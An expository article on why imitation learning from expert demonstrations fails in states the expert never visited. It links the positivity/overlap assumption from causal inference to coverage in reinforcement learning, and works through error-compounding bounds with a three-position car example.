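# Why learning from expert demonstrations fails outside the states the expert visited

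## Demonstrations, support and overlap: the basic concepts

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a machine to perform a task from recordings of an expert performing it. To build a self-driving car, for example, a company can record a careful human driver for some months and train a program to do what the driver did. Writing such a program by hand is hard. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists difficulties that include extracting usable features from raw sensor data and mapping them to motor commands. A learning algorithm can work out both from demonstrations.

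The recordings leave out some situations because the expert is competent. A careful driver stays in the lane, so months of driving may contain no example of a car with two wheels on the verge. If the trained program puts the car there, it will still output a steering command, but the recordings contain no evidence about whether that command is good. The command will depend on the model's assumptions and how it happens to extrapolate.

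Statisticians who study medical treatments find the same gap in hospital records. When doctors never give a drug to patients with a certain condition, the records hold no evidence of what the drug does to such patients. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, this is called a violation of *positivity*, or *overlap*. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), causal inference and reinforcement learning developed with virtually no interaction, which is why many of the ideas below have two names.

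### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples. An *action* is what the decision-maker does in that state. After each action the environment moves to a new state, and in many problems it also returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went. An episode runs for H steps, where H is the *horizon*, and a *trajectory* is the record of one episode. The usual assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to define a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems.

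A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The notation π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. *Expert-only data* are trajectories in which the expert chose every action.

Run a policy many times and count how often each state comes up. The result is the policy's *state distribution*:

d(s) = (1/H) × [P(S₁ = s) + P(S₂ = s) + … + P(S_H = s)]

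Here S₁, S₂, and so on are the states at successive steps, with the policy in control throughout. The policy's *support* is the set of states where d(s) is above zero. One can define it for state-action pairs in the same way. A finite dataset samples only part of the support. An expert who drives all year will eventually skid, so skids belong to the expert's support, but a week of recordings from July probably contains none.

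Imitation learning differs from ordinary supervised learning in that the state distribution depends on the policy. A program that steers a car largely determines which states it encounters a second later, whereas labeling a photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next.

### Three ways to learn from recorded behaviour

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and it doesn't use rewards. Training usually looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over the recorded pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. A state outside the data contributes no term to this sum, so training affects the policy's action there only indirectly, through parameters that the model shares across states.

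*Offline reinforcement learning* also starts from a fixed dataset, but the dataset includes the reward for each recorded step, and the aim is the policy with the highest total reward rather than the most faithful copy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the setting by the restriction that the learner cannot gather further samples. The data need not come from an expert. One of Steier's examples is a treatment policy learned from hospital records, which nobody should deploy without quantified confidence that it improves on current practice. Rewards let the learner compare the actions that people tried, and so find a policy better than theirs, but it cannot make this comparison where people always took the same action.

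*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an unknown reward function from recorded behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good under that function. A reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a policy that earns a lot of the inferred reward. Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour cloning matches the expert's performance, and they show that inverse reinforcement learning can do better than the expert if the learner already knows something about the form of the reward. Unlike a list of actions, a reward function also applies in states the expert never entered, although the inferred function may be incorrect there.

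### Positivity for a single decision

Causal inference often describes effects using *potential outcomes*. For a yes-or-no treatment, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they take the treatment and Y(0) if they do not. A patient cannot do both, so one outcome is always missing. The standard approach is to estimate the missing outcome from similar patients who made the other choice.

Let A be the treatment, Z the patient's recorded characteristics (the *covariates*) and Y the observed outcome. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the average outcome if everyone received treatment a in three lines:

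E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | Z = z] × P(Z = z)

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y | A = a, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

The first line averages within each group of similar patients and then across groups. The second replaces the whole group with the members who took treatment a. That step requires *exchangeability*, which means that within a group, the average potential outcomes are the same for people who took the treatment and people who did not. It also requires positivity, because somebody in the group must have taken the treatment. The last line uses *consistency*, which means that for people who took treatment a, the observed outcome is the potential outcome under a.

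Positivity is the condition that P(A = a | Z = z) is above zero for every treatment a and every group z in the population. If nobody in one group could have taken the treatment, the average for that group's treated members is undefined because there are none. Since the group is part of the population, the sum over groups includes this average and is undefined too.

How much this matters depends on the question. Hospitals do not knowingly give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy, so their records cannot show the average effect of penicillin on *all* patients. The records may still be enough to evaluate the rule "penicillin for everyone except the allergic". Zivich and colleagues weaken the condition for a particular rule, requiring only that each group had a positive chance of receiving the treatment the rule assigns to it. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity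 Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes such changes of question as trading some closeness to the original target for a question that can be answered.

The easiest policy to evaluate is the one that produced the data, because it satisfies the overlap condition automatically. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, recordings of that expert can determine how well the expert does. Without further assumptions, they do not determine the value of a policy that acts differently in the states the expert visits.

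Ignoring the condition produces errors that no check against the data will catch. In an example from *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, a first measurement L₁ is 0 or 1, A is 1 if treatment follows and 0 if it doesn't, and a second measurement is L₂ = L₁ + A. Nobody in the observed data receives the treatment, so the formula "L₂ equals L₁ without treatment and 0 with it" fits every record. For a rule that treats everyone, the formula predicts 0, but the true values are 1 and 2.

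### Positivity over a sequence of decisions

When decisions are made in sequence, each action affects which states come later. For example, a doctor who raises a dose in March will read a different blood pressure in April. The positivity condition therefore has to cover the whole course of treatment. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) states the condition in terms of histories, which contain all measurements so far and all earlier treatments. If a history has positive probability in the data, every admissible treatment must have positive probability after it.

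That is a lot to ask. With two treatments and 100 decisions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible treatment sequences. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, use a weaker version tied to the rule under study. Let π be the policy to evaluate and μ the policy that produced the data. The condition is then:

if π(a | s) > 0, then μ(a | s) > 0, for every state s that π reaches

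The condition is stated only for actions, but it also ensures that μ can reach every state that π can reach, provided both policies start from the same states in the same environment. If μ has a positive chance of taking every first action that π may take, then μ can reach every second state that π can reach. The same reasoning applies to the second action and the third state, and so on up to step H. A policy can therefore leave the support of the data only by taking an action that the data-producing policy would never have taken in that state.

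Positive probabilities can still be too small to be useful. Suppose π is deterministic and μ takes π's action nine times out of ten at every step. The chance that a recorded trajectory agrees with π for 100 steps in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

### Structural and practical violations

A *structural violation* is a lack of overlap that more data from the same source would not fix. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives an example from stroke care. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so if doctors follow the guidelines, even a very large registry will contain no late arrivals who received them. A *practical violation* is a lack of overlap in a finite sample, where the needed cases are possible but rare or absent.

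A structural violation and one that arose by chance can look identical in the data. In a worked example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 members of one group took the treatment. People in this group may be unable to go without it, or each may have had a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Zivich and colleagues attribute the second case to bad luck, but with those numbers one should expect to see no untreated people, since the probability is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. A sample of about 300 people from the group would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one untreated person. If the violation is structural, no sample size will help. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how people came to receive the treatment, which the table does not show.

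Large samples can have practical violations too. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* tried to estimate how well-being in New Zealand would change if all non-attenders began going to religious services. Only about 2 to 3 per cent of them began attending monthly in any given year. Despite having six waves of data and 62 baseline covariates, the study warns against treating its estimates for that question as causal.

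The usual remedy for a practical violation is a statistical model that carries information from well-populated groups to empty ones. This works if the model has the right form, which is an extra assumption. Zivich and colleagues give the example of a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. When each final branch must contain at least ten people, the forest's treatment probabilities are close to those of a simple logistic model. If the minimum is lowered to five, the forest can estimate the chance of going untreated in the 15-person group as exactly zero, and the effect estimate then fails with a division by zero. Choosing this minimum therefore involves a causal assumption that few users would recognize.

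Cars and robots always depend on a model, because camera images vary continuously and the exact same state hardly ever recurs, however much data is collected. Some of the model's predictions interpolate between similar states in the data, while others extrapolate far beyond them.

### Matching the two vocabularies

*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 of them (68 per cent) never mentioned positivity. Studies that used reinforcement learning failed to mention causal assumptions in general more often than those that used a standard family of causal methods. This may be partly because reinforcement learning has its own word, *coverage*, for much the same condition as positivity.

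| Causal inference | Reinforcement and imitation learning |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Action |
| Covariates, or covariate and treatment history | State |
| Propensity (the chance of a treatment given the covariates) | Action probability under the logging policy, which produced the data |
| Dynamic treatment regime | Policy under evaluation, or target policy |
| Outcome | Reward at one step, or total reward |
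| Positivity, overlap | Coverage, support |

The matches are not exact. Rawat points out that coverage corresponds to positivity only after the analyst has fixed the target policy and defined the state. A state in reinforcement learning must contain enough to predict what happens next, while a history in causal inference must also contain whatever influenced both the treatment and the later outcomes. If the human driver braked for a pedestrian whom the camera missed, exchangeability fails even if overlap is good.

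### A car with three positions

As an example of these definitions, a car drives for H = 100 steps. At each step it is in the centre of the road, at the edge or in the ditch, and it can steer left, straight or right. It starts in the centre and earns 1 for each step that it begins there and 0 for every other step. The edge is a single state, with no record of which side of the road the car is on, and there are no hidden variables.

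Any turn in the centre takes the car to the edge. At the edge, steering straight keeps it there, one turn brings it back to the centre, and the other puts it in the ditch permanently. The safe turn is left in world A and right in world B.

| Current position | Steer left | Steer straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (both worlds) | Edge | Centre | Edge |
| Edge, world A | Centre | Edge | Ditch |
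| Edge, world B | Ditch | Edge | Centre |
| Ditch (both worlds) | Ditch | Ditch | Ditch |

The expert always steers straight, stays in the centre for all 100 steps and earns 100. The expert-only data therefore contain only one distinct state-action pair, centre and straight, repeated 100,000 times across a thousand recorded drives.

This expert never turns, so any policy that sometimes turns in the centre violates positivity. The violation is structural and occurs at the turn itself. At the edge, the probability that the expert steers left is undefined rather than zero, because the expert is never there. The two worlds differ only at the edge, so the expert's recordings are the same in both.

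## What expert demonstrations leave undetermined

A learning algorithm given the same recordings returns the same policy, or the same probabilities over policies if it is randomized. In the three-position car example, worlds A and B produce the same recordings however long the expert drives. Any algorithm's policy will therefore steer the same way at the edge in both worlds, although the safe turn is left in A and right in B.

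Suppose the car starts at the edge. The best possible total over 100 steps is then 99, which requires making the safe turn immediately. A policy that turns left earns 99 in world A and 0 in world B, while one that turns right earns 0 in A and 99 in B. Steering straight throughout earns 0 in both. Choosing left or right by coin toss earns 49.5 on average in either world.

No rule can guarantee an average total above 49.5 in both worlds. Let P be the probability that the car's first turn is to the left and Q the probability that it is to the right. The average total is at most 99P in world A and 99Q in world B. Since P + Q cannot exceed 1, at least one of these limits is 49.5 or less. Waiting at the edge for more information doesn't help, because steering straight has the same result in both worlds.

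Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of such data would determine it. Expert demonstrations alone do not identify the correct action in states the expert never visited. This holds for any learning algorithm, so a larger model or a better training method cannot change it.

### The expert's choice, the consequences and their worth

Outside the states the expert visited, the demonstrations don't determine what the expert would do, where each action leads, or how good the results would be. A remedy for one of these gaps may not help with the others.

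If an expert driver would choose well at the edge of the road, the learner only needs to know what the expert would do there and does not need a map of the road. But the expert may not choose well there, because a driver who has never left the centre may have no practice at getting back to it.

Knowing how to steer back to the centre doesn't establish that the car should go there. A driver with a flat tyre, for example, would rather stay at the edge. The expert's habit of driving in the centre is some evidence of what the expert values, but many reward functions are consistent with it.

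Even a learner that also knows all the rewards cannot choose between left and right, because the rewards are the same in both worlds.

### How much a finite sample can miss

The recordings don't include the edge because this expert never goes there. Finite datasets also miss states that the expert rarely visits. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much reward a learner can lose because of such gaps. Their learner receives N trajectories, without rewards, from a deterministic expert in an environment with |S| states. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's.

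They proved that for every learner there is some environment and some expert for which the expected loss is at least of order

min(H, |S|H²/N)

"Of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on |S|, H or N. The loss is capped at H because no policy can lose more than the whole reward.

The proof constructs a family of environments in which not knowing the expert's action in one rare state can lose all the remaining reward. Each environment has one common state, one bad state, and |S| − 2 rare states. At each step, the environment draws each rare state with probability 1/(N + 1) and the common state otherwise. The expert's action for each state and step is chosen at random in advance. Taking that action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a fresh draw. Any other action gives no reward and sends the learner to the bad state, which has no reward and no exit. The expert always receives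 a total reward of H and never enters the bad state.

A learner can copy every action in the recordings. Its difficulty is with rare states that none of the N trajectories happened to visit at the step in question. For any one rare state, this has probability (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N, which is slightly above 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The probability that a new episode draws an unseen state at a given step is therefore at least

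(|S| − 2) / (e(N + 1))

which is of order |S|/N. Because the expert's action there was random, the other recordings contain no clue to it. With two actions, the learner guesses wrong half the time and forfeits the rest of the episode. There are H steps at which this can happen, each costing up to H, hence the H² in the bound.

In a problem with 12 states, two actions and 100 steps, a learner given 1,000 demonstrations has about a 0.37 per cent chance per step of drawing a state it hasn't seen, and half that chance of guessing the wrong action. Its expected loss is about 8.7 out of 100, even if it copies all the demonstrations perfectly.

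A state with probability 1/(N + 1) is the worst case for the learner, because rarer states seldom come up and more common ones are usually in the recordings already. In any environment, a single state adds at most 4/(9N) to the expected probability of meeting an unseen state at a given step, so the |S| states together add at most 4|S|/(9N). Rajaraman and colleagues use this bound to show that behaviour cloning keeps its expected loss within order |S|H²/N, however it acts in unseen states. Up to a constant factor, no other use of the same recordings has a better worst-case guarantee.

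This result is weaker than it may sound. The construction depends on N, so doubling the number of demonstrations produces a new environment with rarer states. In a fixed environment with finitely many states, the probability of meeting an unseen one eventually falls exponentially as N grows. The bound also treats states as unrelated entries in a table, whereas a driver can usually learn something about the next bend from a camera image of the current one. *World Action Planner* (2026) corrects a small technical flaw in the original formula, which gives the common state a negative probability when demonstrations are much scarcer than states.

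### Asking the expert

Rajaraman and colleagues show that the worst-case rate does not improve when the learner, instead of receiving N recordings, acts for N episodes and asks the expert what to do in the states it meets. In their construction, a learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the bad state and learns nothing useful for the rest of that episode. Its best plan is to follow the expert throughout, which produces the same N trajectories it would have received as recordings.

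Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, call the earlier construction pathological because real drivers can usually recover from a mistake. They assume that one wrong action adds at most μ to the loss if the expert's policy takes over afterwards. A learner that can ask the expert can then reduce its loss to order μ|S|H/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, but a learner with only recordings can still lose on the order of |S|H²/N.

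The proof of the second half adds a single recovery action to the bad state. A learner that can ask the expert will find out which action it is. The recordings never show the bad state, so if there are at least H actions, a learner that can't ask has a substantial chance of not finding the right one before the episode ends. The argument is the same as for the car at the edge, but with many possible worlds instead of two.

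The way we count the expert's time also matters. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each state the expert labels rather than each trajectory, and proves that querying the expert interactively can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

### Knowing where actions lead

Knowledge of the environment improves the worst-case rate. Suppose the learner has an exact simulator, which provides the distribution of starting states and the result of every action, but not the rewards or the expert's unrecorded choices. Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called MIMIC-MD for this case.

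The algorithm splits the recordings into two halves. If a state appears in the first half at a given step, the policy copies the expert's action. To choose actions elsewhere, the algorithm finds trajectories in the second half that pass through a state missing from the first, and counts how often they visit each state-action pair from that point on. It can use the simulator to calculate the same frequencies for any candidate policy, and it selects the candidate that matches them most closely. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies with similar visit frequencies earn similar totals under any reward function, so the algorithm doesn't need to know the rewards.

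The expected loss of MIMIC-MD is at most of order

min(H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N)

The second expression is smaller than the one for behaviour cloning by a factor of √H, which is 10 for an episode of 100 steps. The gain comes from planning, because a learner with a simulator can plan how to get back to familiar states, so one mistake need not spoil the remaining steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and that no method can improve on the power 3/2 when there are three or more states.

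### Does a perfect imitator need any of this?

Gaps off the expert's path are harmless if the policy imitates the expert perfectly and starts from the same states in the same environment. If the policy has the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert can reach, then by the same step-by-step reasoning as for overlap, it visits each state exactly as often as the expert does and never leaves the expert's path. An exact copy of the three-position driver, starting in the centre, earns 100 in both worlds.

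However, a learner can rarely copy the expert exactly. Finite recordings miss rare states, and continuous actions, such as steering angles, are hard to match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider an expert whose action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, with a limit on how steep the function can be. From n noiseless examples, a learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its action still differs at least slightly from the expert's with probability 1.

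If a cloned driver makes a wrong turn in only 1 per cent of the steps it spends in the centre, the chance of at least one wrong turn in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After a wrong turn, the policy has to choose an action at the edge.

The car can also end up off-centre without any copying error, if a crosswind pushes it or somebody starts it on the verge. If it was windy during the recordings, the data will include the expert's corrections, so the danger comes from disturbances that the recordings don't include. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets.

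### Assumptions that can restore an answer

The recordings don't determine what to do at the edge, so the learner has to rely on something else. One candidate is *smoothness*, the assumption that similar states call for similar actions or have similar values. Under this assumption, a recorded state constrains the unrecorded states near it, and the constraint weakens with distance. But smoothness can also mislead the learner. The recorded state nearest the edge is the centre, where the expert steers straight, and steering straight at the edge earns no reward in either world.

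Simchowitz and colleagues show that smooth policies can fail even in systems that look easy to control. They construct two systems that settle down if left alone, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable, but its policy would destabilise the other. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. As a result, any smooth, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can make errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the horizon, than the errors achievable on the expert's own states. This holds even if the learner knows the costs.

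A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid this problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Sufficiently varied expert data also solve it, because they show the expert correcting a wide range of deviations. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, avoid the failure in this particular construction, but they don't protect the learner in general if the system itself may be unstable.

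A known model is a strong assumption, but it is not enough without a goal. Even with a perfect simulator, MIMIC-MD would not settle what the car should do at the edge. If the car starts in the centre, neither the recordings nor any policy that copies them reaches the edge, so every action there matches the expert's visit frequencies equally well. Adding the goal of returning to states the expert visited settles what to do, but relies on the assumption that those states are good to be in.

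The remaining option is to restrict the class of policies that the expert might be following. If a finite list Π contains the expert's policy, the 2026 paper *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* reports a guarantee of order H log|Π|/N for deterministic experts, which tightens as the list gets shorter. The paper compares this with the H²/N rate for tables of unrelated states. The two rates are compatible because, with |A| actions and a free choice at every state and step, there are |A|^(|S|H) deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number contains a factor of H, so the guarantee again scales as H²/N.

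Such a restriction can also determine actions in unseen states. Rajaraman and colleagues study experts that use a linear rule to choose between two actions. The rule scores each action with a weighted sum of known features, and the expert takes the action with the higher score. Every recorded choice rules out some weights. If all the remaining weights favour the same action in a state, the learner knows what the expert would do there, even if the expert never visited it. In every other state, some of the remaining weights favour one action and some favour the other, so the learner may guess wrong.

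For example, suppose we assume that a driver always steers one way when the car is right of the centre line and the other way when it is left of the line. One recording of a left turn at 10 centimetres to the right then implies that the driver would also turn left at a metre to the right. If there is a barrier at 50 centimetres and the driver would stop beyond it, that inference is wrong, and no recording from the near side of the barrier would show the mistake.

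## How small errors carry a policy away from the expert's states

A cloned policy usually leaves the expert's states by making a mistake. Even rare mistakes can do great damage, because a single one can spoil every later step. *Compounding error* occurs when early mistakes lead to states where further mistakes are more likely or more harmful. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

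### One mistake and the steps after it

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, which is the share of steps in the expert's episodes at which the policy would choose a different action. If the expert and the policy start in the same state and every chance event turns out the same way for both, they visit the same states until they first choose different actions.

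Let ε_t be the probability that they disagree about the expert's state at step t. The first disagreement comes at step t with probability at most ε_t, and from then on the policy can lose at most the rewards of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Therefore

expected loss ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + … + ε_H ≤ H × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H) = εH²

The last step holds because ε is the average of the ε_t. A program that labels H unrelated photographs with the same error rate makes only εH mistakes on average. The extra factor of H appears because a policy's mistakes can change its later inputs.

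The loss can grow this fast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own previous prediction instead. With an error rate of 1 per cent in training, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with one if the errors were independent.

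The three-position car behaves similarly. Take again the cloned driver that makes a wrong turn in 1 per cent of the steps it begins in the centre. If its rule at the edge is also wrong, the car never comes back, so it begins step t in the centre with probability 0.99^(t−1). Its expected total over 100 steps is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 63.4

If the rule at the edge is right, each wrong turn loses the reward from a single step, and the expected total is 99.0. The table gives the losses relative to the expert, who earns the full H.

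| Error rate in the centre | Horizon | Loss if the edge rule is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 36.6 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the loss under the right rule and nearly quadruples it under the wrong one. Both policies have the same error rate on the expert's states, so testing on held-out recordings of the expert cannot distinguish them.

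### Recoverability

Whether mistakes compound depends partly on μ, the limit introduced earlier on what one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. To define it exactly, let Q_t(s, a) be the expected reward from step t onwards if the car, robot or program takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call μ the recoverability parameter and define it as

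μ = the largest value of Q_t(s, expert's action) − Q_t(s, a), over all states, actions and steps

or zero if no action is worse than the expert's. This can be as large as H if a mistake can forfeit the whole episode.

Ross and colleagues use this quantity to prove a bound that grows only linearly with the horizon. They consider a policy that controls the first t steps and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one of the policy's actions, which costs at most μ times the probability that the two differ. Moving it from the beginning of the episode to the end takes H such changes, so

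expected loss ≤ μHε′

Here ε′ is the policy's error rate on the states the policy itself visits. Expert-only data measure ε, the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits, and the two rates can be very different.

Suppose the expert in the car example would make the safe turn at the edge. Then μ is 98 for a drive that starts in the centre, because a wrong turn at the edge on the second step forfeits the remaining 98 steps. Replacing the ditch with a guard rail, so that a wrong turn at the edge leaves the car there, lowers μ to 1. But a cloned driver that steers into the rail for the rest of the drive still earns only 63.4. Its error rate is 1 per cent on the expert's states and about 37 per cent on the states it visits itself, so the bound allows a loss of 37.

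An environment where mistakes can be corrected helps only if the learner has been trained to correct them. Interactive methods such as DAgger provide this training by asking the expert which actions to take in states the learner has reached.

### When the expert has been there too

Expert-only data can also teach recovery if the expert sometimes visits the states where the learner ends up. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, express this as a limit C on how many times more often the learner visits any state than the expert does. The learner's error rate on its own states is then at most Cε, which gives

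expected loss ≤ the smaller of μCεH and εH²

They divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations. In the "Easy" regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, so more data can drive ε to zero and no error is left to compound. In the "Hard" regime, no policy in the class matches the expert and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so C is infinite. A learner that cannot consult the expert again may then lose on the order of εH². In the "Goldilocks" regime, between these two, the class still cannot match the expert but C is finite. For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find which states the learner visits and adjusting the training to suit them.

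C depends on the learned policy as well as on the expert. If the expert spends 0.5 per cent of its time at the edge and the learner spends 1 per cent, C is at least 2. If the learner got stuck there for 40 per cent of its time, C would be at least 80. The recordings alone are therefore not enough to determine C, even though they contain some examples of recovery.

The average error rate also doesn't show where the errors occur. When a human driver brakes for a yellow light, the driver's previous action predicts the current one at almost every step. A policy that sees its own previous action can achieve a low ε by repeating it, and will then be wrong mainly at the few moments when the action should change. If it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine attributed such failures to policies that misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues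 reply that the learner in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right policy with enough data covering all situations. They blame limited data and limited policy classes, which lead to errors that feedback then magnifies.

They also found that plain behaviour cloning does very well on common imitation learning benchmarks, as long as the policy class is broad enough. These benchmarks are therefore in the Easy regime, and success on them is weak evidence about systems that cannot fully match their expert.

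### Counting faulty episodes instead of faulty steps

Even in the Easy regime, a learner with finitely many demonstrations will make some errors. Foster and colleagues showed that the εH² bound, which seems to imply that long tasks need far more demonstrations than short ones, is often too pessimistic.

A per-step error rate does not determine how many episodes contain an error. A policy could be wrong at every step in 1 per cent of the expert's episodes and right at every step in the rest. Its ε would be 0.01, and it would lose at most 1 out of a possible 100 on average. The cloned driver above has the same ε but makes a wrong turn in 63 per cent of episodes.

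Let ρ be the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement with the expert. If R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, the expected loss is at most Rρ. The value of ρ is the same on the expert's episodes as on the policy's own, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. This removes the step that introduced the second factor of H in the earlier argument.

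The recordings also limit ρ directly. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ρ of episodes will match all N recorded episodes with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN). Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list Π that includes the expert's policy. Adding up the probabilities for all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the recordings has

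ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N

The expected loss is then at most R log(|Π|/δ)/N, and H does not appear in this expression.

Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that output probabilities. They analyse behaviour cloning in its usual form, which maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded steps. Researchers call this minimising the *log loss*. It selects the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. They measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole trajectories τ:

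D² = Σ_τ (√P_learner(τ) − √P_expert(τ))²

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Standard results on maximum likelihood imply that D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N with probability at least 1 − δ. If the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most 4D², so the expected loss is at most 4R × D².

For the loss not to grow with the horizon, R must stay fixed as H increases. R is fixed if, for example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing its task and nothing along the way. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound is linear in H, which is still better than quadratic. The policy class must also contain the expert's policy.

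Finally, log|Π| must not grow with H, which usually requires the policy to share its parameters across steps. A table with one rule per state satisfies this, but if the table has a separate rule for every state and step, log|Π| grows with H. With R = H, the rate is then quadratic in H again, as in the |S|H²/N lower bound.

Better training can reduce the loss only so far. For rewards of up to 1 per step, Foster and colleagues construct problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which no method can guarantee a loss below order H/N. This holds even for methods that can query the expert, and even though μ is 1 in these problems. If the expert randomises its actions, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

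They also tested whether longer tasks are harder to imitate in practice. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right, and from 50 to 300 steps in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert but started from new random weights. They rescaled rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every length. For a given number of recorded episodes, the loss in Walker2d was about the same at every episode length. In BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer episodes contain more recorded actions.

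The results were less clean when a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The loss rose with the length of the sequence, and so did the norms of the expert network's weights. Foster and colleagues take the larger norms as a sign that longer sequences require a more complex policy, and hence a larger class of policies.

These experiments support the claim that long episodes need not cause compounding error, but they test it under favourable conditions, because giving the imitator the expert's architecture puts it in or near the Easy regime. In Walker2d, cloning with squared error did about as well as cloning with log loss, so the experiment does not show that the choice of loss prevented compounding. Strictly, the theorem does not cover Walker2d, because the expert there is deterministic with real-valued actions, and the imitator's Gaussian policy has zero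 probability of reproducing an exact value.

### When actions are continuous

Exact agreement is a sensible standard for discrete actions, such as pressing a button, but not for continuous ones, such as turning a steering wheel. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learner may fail to match continuous actions exactly even when it gets very close to them. A policy whose steering is always off by a thousandth of a degree has ε = 1 and ρ = 1, so neither bound above rules out the largest possible loss. It makes more sense to measure the average distance between the policy's action and the expert's, and to ask whether small distances stay small.

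A learner's small errors can compound even in a system that is *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effect of a small push shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, apart from an initial constant. Simchowitz and colleagues showed this with a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart.

The core of the proof fits in two dimensions. The demonstrations cover deviations in one direction, while in the other direction the expert never strays. Close to the target state, any smooth deterministic policy is nearly linear, so it reacts to a deviation x in the unfamiliar direction by adding some multiple ax. For one choice of the construction's parameters, the deviation one step later is

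(1.2 + a)x in system 1

(−0.95 + a)x in system 2

The expert for system 1 uses a = −1.2 and the expert for system 2 uses a = 0.95. Each expert removes the deviation in one step in its own system, but in the other system it would multiply the deviation's size by 2.15 at every step.

The learner has to choose one value of a without knowing which system it is in. The two factors always differ by 2.15, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which gives factors of 1.075 and −1.075. In either system, the deviation then grows almost 1,400-fold every 100 steps until it is too large for the linear approximation to hold.

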